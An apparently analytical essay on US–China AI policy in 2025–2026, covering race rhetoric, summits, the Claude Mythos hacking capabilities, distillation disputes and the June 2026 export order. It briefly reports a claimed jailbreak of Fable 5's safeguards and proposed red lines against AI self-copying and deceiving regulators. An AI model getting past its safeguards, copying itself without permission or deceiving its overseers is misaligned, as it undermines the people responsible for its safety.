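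The White House's AI Action Plan, issued in July 2025, proposed to remove regulations, build data centres faster, discourage US states from regulating AI and spread American technology abroad. The Trump administration still described AI as a race, but its goal differed from that of Biden's officials, who had wanted to reach AGI before China did. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

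### How the wording changed

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Chinese ministries | "cultivate new momentum for economic development" |
| July 2017 | China's State Council | "a new focus of international competition" |
| 2021 | US security commission | China's progress "should concern all Americans" |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping, to the Politburo | "a strategic technology" |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | "a race to achieve global dominance in AI" |
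| July 2025 | Li Qiang, China's premier | "global solidarity" |

Events in the United States fit the theory of securitization fairly well. People in authority presented Chinese AI as a danger to the nation, and the government then took measures that companies and free-trade politicians would once have resisted. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer.

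In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Senators accepted that China was a rival, but not that the rivalry justified the ban.

Securitization describes China less well. The audience for the 2017 plan was mainly other officials, and Creemers and colleagues note that the drafters included some phrases only to soothe rival departments. The police and censors already had wide powers, so it is hard to identify an exceptional measure that the new language made possible. By 2025 Chinese leaders were speaking differently to different audiences. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* quotes Xi describing AI to the Politburo as "a strategic technology" and links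 this to a drive for self-reliance in chips, which American controls had made more urgent. Three months later, in Shanghai, Li offered foreign guests cooperation on AI governance.

### Was there a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has called the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, a "dangerous fiction". He and Kristy Loke argue in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China, that the real race was between American companies, which used China to justify it. They report that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon and doubted that current methods would produce it. The government had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a crash programme. When Chinese models caught up in 2024, officials responded by promoting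 the use of AI throughout the economy.

Transformer adds that the resulting policy, called AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese government had not tried to bring the country's computing power together in one place, which a state project to build AGI would require. China's economic planners compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI had told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", but one of the officials later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

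These two articles are not independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the second. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is a foundation whose influence it describes. Neither fact refutes the argument, which rests largely on public Chinese policy.

Other analysts regard the contest as real. Williams (2025) calls the struggle for leadership in AI and innovation the defining geopolitical contest of the century, and quotes Xi calling it the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". China's 2017 plan set a date for world leadership, and the government backed it with money. By early 2018, according to Ding, public funds had put more than $1 billion into Chinese start-ups and were increasingly favouring healthcare and AI. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has said that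 AGI is now the company's primary objective.

This evidence shows that China wanted to lead in AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do not deny, but not that its government was trying to build AGI first. American officials who assumed it was trying to do so were inferring Chinese aims from what American companies wanted. Their mistake was like that of the missile-gap analysts, who had inferred Soviet plans from what Soviet factories could produce.

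Spending figures are weak evidence for the sceptics' case. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. But Chinese companies had less capital and could not freely buy the best chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on computing power would not have made sense for them. Low spending could mean that China did not want AGI, or that American controls had kept it from trying. A government in that position might start racing once it had enough chips or stronger reasons to expect success.

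Some analysts doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent lead. Writers in Lawfare argue that AI competition has no end point, and that rivals copy new methods so quickly that racing ahead often helps those rivals. A Lowy Institute commentary expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, much as the Soviet Union followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. Ó hÉigeartaigh, though, accepts that AI could at some point make a lead permanent. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that the competition and its risks are real, but that a strategy of maximum speed and maximum denial could make the outcome worse.

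Belief in a race can make it more real. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out. A Chinese participant told her group that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one anecdote, but it shows how the security dilemma could work in AI.

### Safety in Chinese and American documents

Chinese officials promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2017. At first they were mainly concerned with the content AI might produce. Rules from 2021 and 2023 required companies whose services could influence public opinion to register their algorithms and submit security assessments. In 2024 official concerns broadened. A draft technical standard mentioned that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, though a later draft dropped the reference. That July the Communist Party's Central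 Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. In February 2025 Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of the two countries' positions. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and legal scholars. They read each document line by line in its original language and marked 430 passages about AI risks or governance. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and resolved differences between their judgments by discussion.

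| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing, including deliberate attacks; outside audits; registration; labels on AI-generated content; new institutions |
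| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on data or computing power; pilot schemes |

Agreement was strongest on matters that hardly anyone would oppose. On dangerous capabilities, the two countries could use the same words for different concerns. A benchmark from a Chinese state think tank tested whether models gave out information on hazardous chemicals, but classed such information as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much a model would actually help someone build a weapon. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the ambiguity because it means both "safety" and "security". The researchers found some concern about AI escaping human control in Chinese documents, but much more in American ones.

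The American half of the comparison was soon out of date. About 85 per cent of the American passages came from nine executive-branch documents, and Trump revoked the most important, Biden's order, before the study appeared. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues still expected some continuity, because both administrations had kept export controls, worked on technical standards and been willing to talk to China about a few critical matters.

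### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration. The nonbinding declaration acknowledged risks to privacy and fairness, as well as possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. When governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, China did not join their statement, although the Chinese AI developer Zhipu signed a set of safety pledges for companies.

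The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought together scientists from China and Western countries, much as the Pugwash conferences had during the Cold War. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators, but neither the US nor the Chinese government adopted the list.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its technology. China saw the chip controls as one of the main problems, but the United States did not regard them as negotiable. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two governments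 did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

In a joint statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi did agree that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's agreement was new, since the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The statement provided for no inspections and did not define human control. It left both countries free to use AI in early-warning systems or to advise commanders, where a mistake could also lead to war.

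Like the hotline of 1963, the Lima statement dealt with a danger both sides shared and required them to give up very little. Neither leader wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government proposed limits on computing power or on training new models, which would have affected the lead Washington wanted to keep and the growth Beijing wanted from AI. The Carnegie Endowment noted that AI was on the leaders' agenda again when Trump went to Beijing in May 2026.

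## Claude Mythos and the US–China talks on AI, 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at breaking into computers to release to the public. Five weeks later President Donald Trump discussed AI with President Xi Jinping in Beijing. By late November the two had met three times and agreed on a dialogue about AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to an American account, a rule about military AI. During those months the US government also accused Chinese companies of copying American models and tightened its controls on chips.

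### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from special training, so other companies could expect their own models to acquire it.

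An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do damage or take control. Anthropic gave Mythos and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, flaws in the Firefox browser to exploit. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

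Anthropic gains from making Mythos sound powerful, but the British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and it did so in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders watching it, so the test could not show whether Mythos would succeed against a well-guarded one.

Anthropic held the model back from sale and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in that software before anyone else had a comparable model.

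The plan depended on developers repairing the flaws before rivals could find them. More than 99 per cent were still unrepaired when Anthropic made its announcement. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model finds 3,000 flaws and developers can repair 100 a week, so that repairing them all takes 30 weeks, or about seven months. If a rival builds an equally capable model after seven months, none of those flaws are still open. If the rival needs only four months, about 1,300 remain. Real repairs take longer to work because many users install them late. A country's lead in AI could therefore matter for defence as well as for prestige or profit.

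Mythos also fits badly into Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive technology. Defenders and attackers search for flaws in the same way and differ only in what they do with the results, so an outsider cannot tell from the search whether it is meant for attack or defense.

### Washington's response

That week Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the danger. Many banks run old software, and they depend on one another for payments, so an attack on one can quickly become a problem for the rest.

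Officials also took a new interest in testing models. In 2025 the Trump administration had treated talk of AI safety mainly as an obstacle to winning. In early May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI to examine their models before release. Trump also issued an executive order, which critics called light.

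This was a modest reaction to what officials were describing as a danger to the banking system. In securitization terms, people in authority had declared a threat and much of their audience believed them, but they did not ask for exceptional measures against the companies building the technology. The administration mostly asked companies to cooperate, whereas after Sputnik Congress had accepted a federal role in schools that it had resisted for years.

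One reason may be that this time the U.S. government was surprised by an American company, whereas Sputnik was Soviet and DeepSeek was Chinese. Officials could read the announcement both as a warning about AI and as proof that the United States was ahead, and the second reading gave them a reason not to slow the company down.

### Beijing's response

Chinese officials saw Mythos as a rival's progress, and some feared that the United States had acquired a cyber weapon. Chinese banks, hospitals and ministries use much of the same software as American ones. Anthropic's partners would learn about the flaws first, and Chinese officials could not rule out that they would pass some to American intelligence agencies before fixing them. Anthropic called its programme defensive, as W. G. Nicholson had called the British railway to Seistan in 1903. Chinese officers had about as much reason to trust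 that description as Russian officers had then.

Being shut out also caused resentment. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies, and it chose no Chinese organisation as a partner. From a Chinese point of view, the United States was finding the holes in everybody's software and letting its own companies mend theirs first. (Limits on foreign access in June 2026 raised a similar complaint elsewhere.)

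A harder problem for China was what to do when one of its own models caught up with Mythos. Chinese companies had won users around the world by publishing models that anyone could download. A company cannot recall these models once they are downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. If a Chinese company published a model as capable as Mythos, criminals could use it to attack Chinese computers as easily as American ones. The government would have to choose between restricting its most successful companies and accepting that risk.

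So the Chinese fear in April was mostly of the United States, but it included the start of a fear that both governments could share.

### Beijing, 13–15 May

Trump's visit to China was the first by an American president in nine years, as Fudan University (2026) noted in a hopeful commentary on what it meant for AI. AI did not appear in the official accounts of the first day, but Bessent confirmed that the delegations were discussing guardrails, a loose term for safeguards or limits. In the same remarks, reported in The News International's *Trump's Beijing summit 2026*, he said it was of "utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.

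The two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. By this reasoning, talks would help the United States compete better with China, so someone could support them without believing that the two countries faced a shared danger.

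Most of the summit was about subjects other than AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) opened with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and listed trade deals. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found a "mutually useful ambiguity". The Americans were promoting deals while the Chinese promoted a doctrine, and they meant different things by "stability".

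Chips were part of the wider bargain. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, describes how each side had relaxed some pressure over the previous six months. The United States had eased controls on certain AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while keeping strict limits on the best chips and the machines that make them. China had suspended its own controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics, until November 2026. Trump confirmed on his flight home that AI guardrails and the H200 had both come up. The Next Web considered this more a procedural signal than a policy announcement, and the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* judged that strategic competition had not changed at all.

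### Washington, 23–25 September

In July, Reuters reported that the two governments would hold AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Three days after the report, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026).

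By September AI safety had become a more prominent political issue in the United States. Over the summer there had been an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website for sharing AI models. The heads of OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the day Xi's visit began. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that month over what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher still at the company had estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade.

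ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back his company's development. Altman wrote that no competitive pressure on American companies "should justify recklessness". Amodei still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

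Trump did not follow them. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters that month. On the morning of 24 September he wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi's opening remarks hardly supported that description, as he spoke of a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control".

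American officials had already prepared a more limited measure. Before the summit, economic officials from the two countries met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Bessent concentrated on the channel for reporting AI incidents. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, wrote that the presidents had not reached a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis* (2026)). The White House published its terms late that night.

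The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session due in November, and agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official versions, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The American text uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", the term Trump had begun using for AI in general. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to adopt it, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

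Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the governments had left unclear which incidents the channel would cover and what each side would tell the other. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents had specified both.

Rules for reporting incidents are harder to settle for AI than for nuclear power. Swedish workers detected radiation from Chernobyl, so the Soviet government could not hide the accident for long. But a company could lose control of an AI model, or have one stolen, without anyone abroad noticing, and a government that reported the incident would reveal a weakness in its own laboratories. If someone used AI to attack a power grid in one country, the other government might be the main suspect. A US–China channel could still help a government explain that it was not behind an attack, which is close to how President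 Johnson used the 1963 hotline during the Middle East war of 1967.

At the same summit, the US and China planned a memorandum on military crisis communications and extended their trade war truce by two months (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)).

### The dispute over copying

About two weeks before Xi arrived, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training a model on a strong model's answers to large numbers of questions. The newly trained model gains some of the strong model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. In February Anthropic had reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

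Developers everywhere use distillation, and it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency that it was one factor among several.

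How much Chinese progress depends on copying American models affects policy. If most of it does, American companies can slow it by watching their customers more closely, and withholding a model like Mythos from the public keeps it from imitators as well as criminals. If Chinese developers would have made most of the progress anyway, these measures would delay them only slightly. Neither Reuters source was neutral, and outsiders have no good way to measure how much of a model's ability came from another model's answers.

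Asia Times expected intellectual property and the risks of the most advanced models to be near the top of the September agenda. The United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel despite the accusation.

### Chip controls and Shenzhen, November

On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

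Six days later, and three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could sometimes pay to use one in another country. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them because they were trying to develop their own.

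American politics may explain some of the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after press reports that US security services suspected a woman close to him of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia had said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised its secrets. True or not, the story made selling chips to China harder to defend. Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had disagreed about the restrictions, though Bessent later played this down.

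Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three accounts of what they agreed on AI differ considerably.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together on safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". It mentions no agreement on military decisions.

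Trump told NBC that he and China's leader had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He admitted that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The quotations come from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published by BigGo Finance, a minor financial site. The article also quotes him as saying the same day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

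Bessent gave the most specific account, in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The systems, he said, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the trip's main achievements. He did not mention the exchange of testing methods that he had expected ten days earlier.

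If Bessent was right, the understanding goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments recorded the Lima understanding in their own accounts of the meeting, while the Shenzhen understanding rests on the word of one American official and a Chinese account that is consistent with it but doesn't confirm it. The words "major" and "involved" are also vague. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets drawn up by a computer is involved in the decision. At the end of November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

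| Meeting | What the two sides agreed on AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | To begin talks on AI safety | When officials would meet |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in major military actions, according to Bessent; "minimum guardrails", according to Trump | What "major", "involvement" and "minimum" mean |

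The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main unresolved issue there is trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

### Why they talked

The order of events is consistent with fear of a shared danger as a motive for the talks. The Biden administration had held talks with China in Geneva, but no second round followed. AI returned to the leaders' agenda within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and the incident channel followed a summer in which AI incidents had become political news. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides had an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it very difficult to act aggressively together.

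Her second point matters as much as her first. Fear can explain why officials wanted a telephone line, but very frightened officials would presumably have decided what to use it for. It is also uncertain that the two governments feared the same thing, since each described a danger that came from the other. Chinese officials worried in April about an American model, and Bessent complained in November of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

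Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Asia Times reports that they pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models had been small for some time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In late 2026 they were still some months behind. Such estimates leave out models that outsiders cannot test. The gap in chips is probably much larger. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind", though he was defending his government's controls at the time.

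A lag of several months was therefore not new in 2026, and a narrowing gap cannot by itself explain why the talks resumed that spring. A better explanation combines the gap with a change in what a model several months behind would soon be able to do. When the leading models mainly wrote text and computer code, a short Chinese lag was a commercial problem for American companies. After Mythos, it meant that a second country, and perhaps anyone with an internet connection, might soon have a tool for breaking into banks.

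The wider trade truce explains much about the form of the talks. The treasury secretary, who also negotiated on tariffs, led them for the United States, and economic officials prepared the incident channel. At each summit AI was one of many items, alongside soybeans, rare earths, Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Both governments wanted results to announce, and a dialogue required smaller concessions than a tariff cut. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought the two sides might build trust by starting with farm goods, which he saw as relatively easy, and considered AI one of the contentious subjects. Chips are contentious, but talking about AI safety had turned out to be fairly easy.

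The November chip controls were a partial test of whether China had an interest in AI safety separate from its wider relationship with the United States. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials had treated American restrictions as one of the main problems. In 2026 the United States imposed new ones three days before a summit, and Xi still met Trump and spoke in favour of cooperation on AI risks. This suggests that China valued the relationship, or the AI talks, enough to put up with the controls. It is unclear which, because the trade truce also survived. If the truce collapsed and the AI channel stayed open, that would be much better evidence of a separate interest in safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already saw the chip controls, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as threats to the détente.

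The American elections explain less. Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterms in early November. If Trump had wanted an AI agreement to win votes, he would probably have promoted guardrails before the election, when concern about AI was rising, but he ruled them out in September. He spoke of "minimum guardrails" only after the defeat. He may have been adjusting to public opinion, but he attacked regulation on the same day. Farm exports are a more convincing electoral motive for the Shenzhen meeting. Chen thought an agricultural deal could help Trump in farming states where his party had lost ground.

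Mythos probably did most to put AI safety on the agenda, and the truce gave the two presidents regular occasions to discuss it and a reason to announce something. Neither explains why there was already interest in talks a year or more earlier. In 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos, RAND had recommended contact over incident reporting, so officials who wanted a modest proposal already had one.

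### New methods for old aims

In Hermann's terms, the Trump administration adopted a new instrument in 2026 but kept its goal. It held its first AI talks with China, as the Biden administration had done before it. In both May and November, Bessent combined guardrails with keeping the American lead. He said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

The military understanding is the closest to an exception. A promise to keep humans in every major military decision could become a disadvantage if AI systems came to fight faster than people can think. For now it barely constrains the United States, because Pentagon policy has required commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force since 2012. China accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024. If its leaders have now extended it to all major operations, they have given up a possible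 future advantage. However, their own account of the meeting does not include that commitment.

China's aims also look much the same as before. Its government still wanted to use AI for economic growth and to have its own supply of chips, and the November controls gave it another reason to want its own chips. But it became willing to discuss AI risks with Washington while the chip dispute went on, which is again a change of method.

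Some people in companies did change their aims in 2026. When Amodei announced a slowdown, he accepted the risk of falling behind, which he had warned against for years. Neither the US nor the Chinese government did the same. Nothing in the September terms or reported from Shenzhen required either country to cancel a weapon, delay a model or sell a chip.

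## Countries that depend on American or Chinese AI

On 12 June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two American AI models, with no exception for allies. Most governments rely on models built by companies in the United States or China. Some had worried about this dependence for years, but few had expected to lose access overnight or to have Washington take it away.

### The order of 12 June

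Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June. The next day a well-known figure claimed on X to have bypassed its safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

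When the US ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to two of its top models, the company could not easily sort users by nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

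The government's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about one technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company, which had a commercial interest in the matter, said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that no developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that American officials feared military or intelligence agencies in China and Russia would misuse such models, and that the director of the CIA compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons.

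After two weeks the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Fortune (2026)). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls, and the reported terms included no guarantee of notice or explanation for foreign customers if he did.

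### What the allies did

Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Britain had a better claim than most countries because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained, "British hospitals were piloting it. Not any more" (quoted by IAPP).

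President Emmanuel Macron said at the G7 summit in France that his country would not buy American models if someone could "just flip the switch". The threat was weak because France could not buy anything as good elsewhere. The economist Clemens Fuest, cited by DW, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5 per cent, against 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted more American AI and a firmer promise that it would keep working, and asked for "broad and inclusive" access to American models.

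Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Grenada Chronicle).

These governments feared that the United States, though friendly, would withdraw AI systems their hospitals and companies had come to rely on, for its own reasons and without asking them. Many of them proposed AI sovereignty as the remedy, meaning the ability to keep using important AI systems without another government's permission. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes how French and Dutch politicians from the centre to the far right called for it within a week.

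But the idea predated the order. The European Commission had proposed a package of measures on technological sovereignty earlier that month. *Dependence Day* (2026), which the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the shutdown, notes that people had been invoking the threat of a "kill switch" for months. Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects. Governments had planned many of these projects before June, so the order mostly gave existing supporters of sovereign AI the proof they had lacked.

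Cameron Kerry faced a similar situation as acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. President Barack Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European distrust outlasted the reforms that followed, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Kerry argues that the 2026 order undermined Washington's own plan to have the world run on American AI. He may be right, but it is too early to see lost sales, and governments often keep buying from suppliers they resent.

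Forty-six countries with such different needs might also be copying one another. Martha Finnemore's theory would predict this if a national AI model had become something a modern state is supposed to have, like the science agencies of the 1950s. But these countries also became dependent on the same few companies at the same time, which gave them a practical reason to want their own models. A better test of the theory would be whether governments keep paying for national models that few people use.

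### Building, borrowing and writing rules

India has tried to build its own AI. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. By the end of 2025 the programme offered Indian companies and researchers about 38,000 AI processors at subsidised prices. It also gave the start-up Sarvam access to about 4,000 Nvidia chips to train models from scratch. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a model for Indian languages with 105 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

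That is a lot to achieve with so little money. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025, so India's whole five-year budget would have covered about six days of Microsoft's spending. Modi's request at the G7 suggests that he did not consider Indian models a replacement for American ones. India also still needs foreign chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's imports of the most advanced chips, but Trump's officials withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply.

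Singapore has taken a cheaper route. Its national programme for language models began in 2023 with 70 million Singapore dollars (about US$52 million). Its SEA-LION models adapt existing open models to Southeast Asian languages. Earlier versions were based on American models, but in November 2025 the programme released one based on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the programme's own tests, this version handled the region's languages better than any other open model with fewer than 200 billion parameters, and it is small enough to run on a good laptop.

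Nobody can switch off a model that is already on a Singaporean computer, but if Alibaba stopped publishing its models, or Beijing stopped it from doing so, Singapore would be left with older models while others moved to newer ones. Beijing has had more reason to consider such a ban since Mythos. A foreign model may also have political restrictions built in by its developer, or flaws that are hard to find.

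Britain has put more effort into influencing the rules. It hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023 and gave £100 million in initial funding to the body that became its AI Security Institute. Developers let the institute test models before release, access that few other governments have. Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). But its expertise did not get it an exemption in June 2026.

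| Country and strategy | Initial public money | Result | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: build | About $1.25 billion over five years | About 38,000 subsidised processors; national-language models | Foreign chips |
| Singapore: adapt an open Chinese model | About $52 million | Strong results in regional languages, on its own tests | New versions from Alibaba |
| Britain: shape the rules | £100 million | Early access for testing | The consent of American companies and officials |

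The sums cover different things, so they do not show which strategy is the best value. A country can combine all three, but none of them makes it independent. Kerry and colleagues at Brookings doubt that even the United States or China could develop AI entirely alone. They recommend choosing where independence matters most. For a hospital, that could mean keeping an older model on its own computers in case a better one becomes unavailable.

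### The World AI Cooperation Organization

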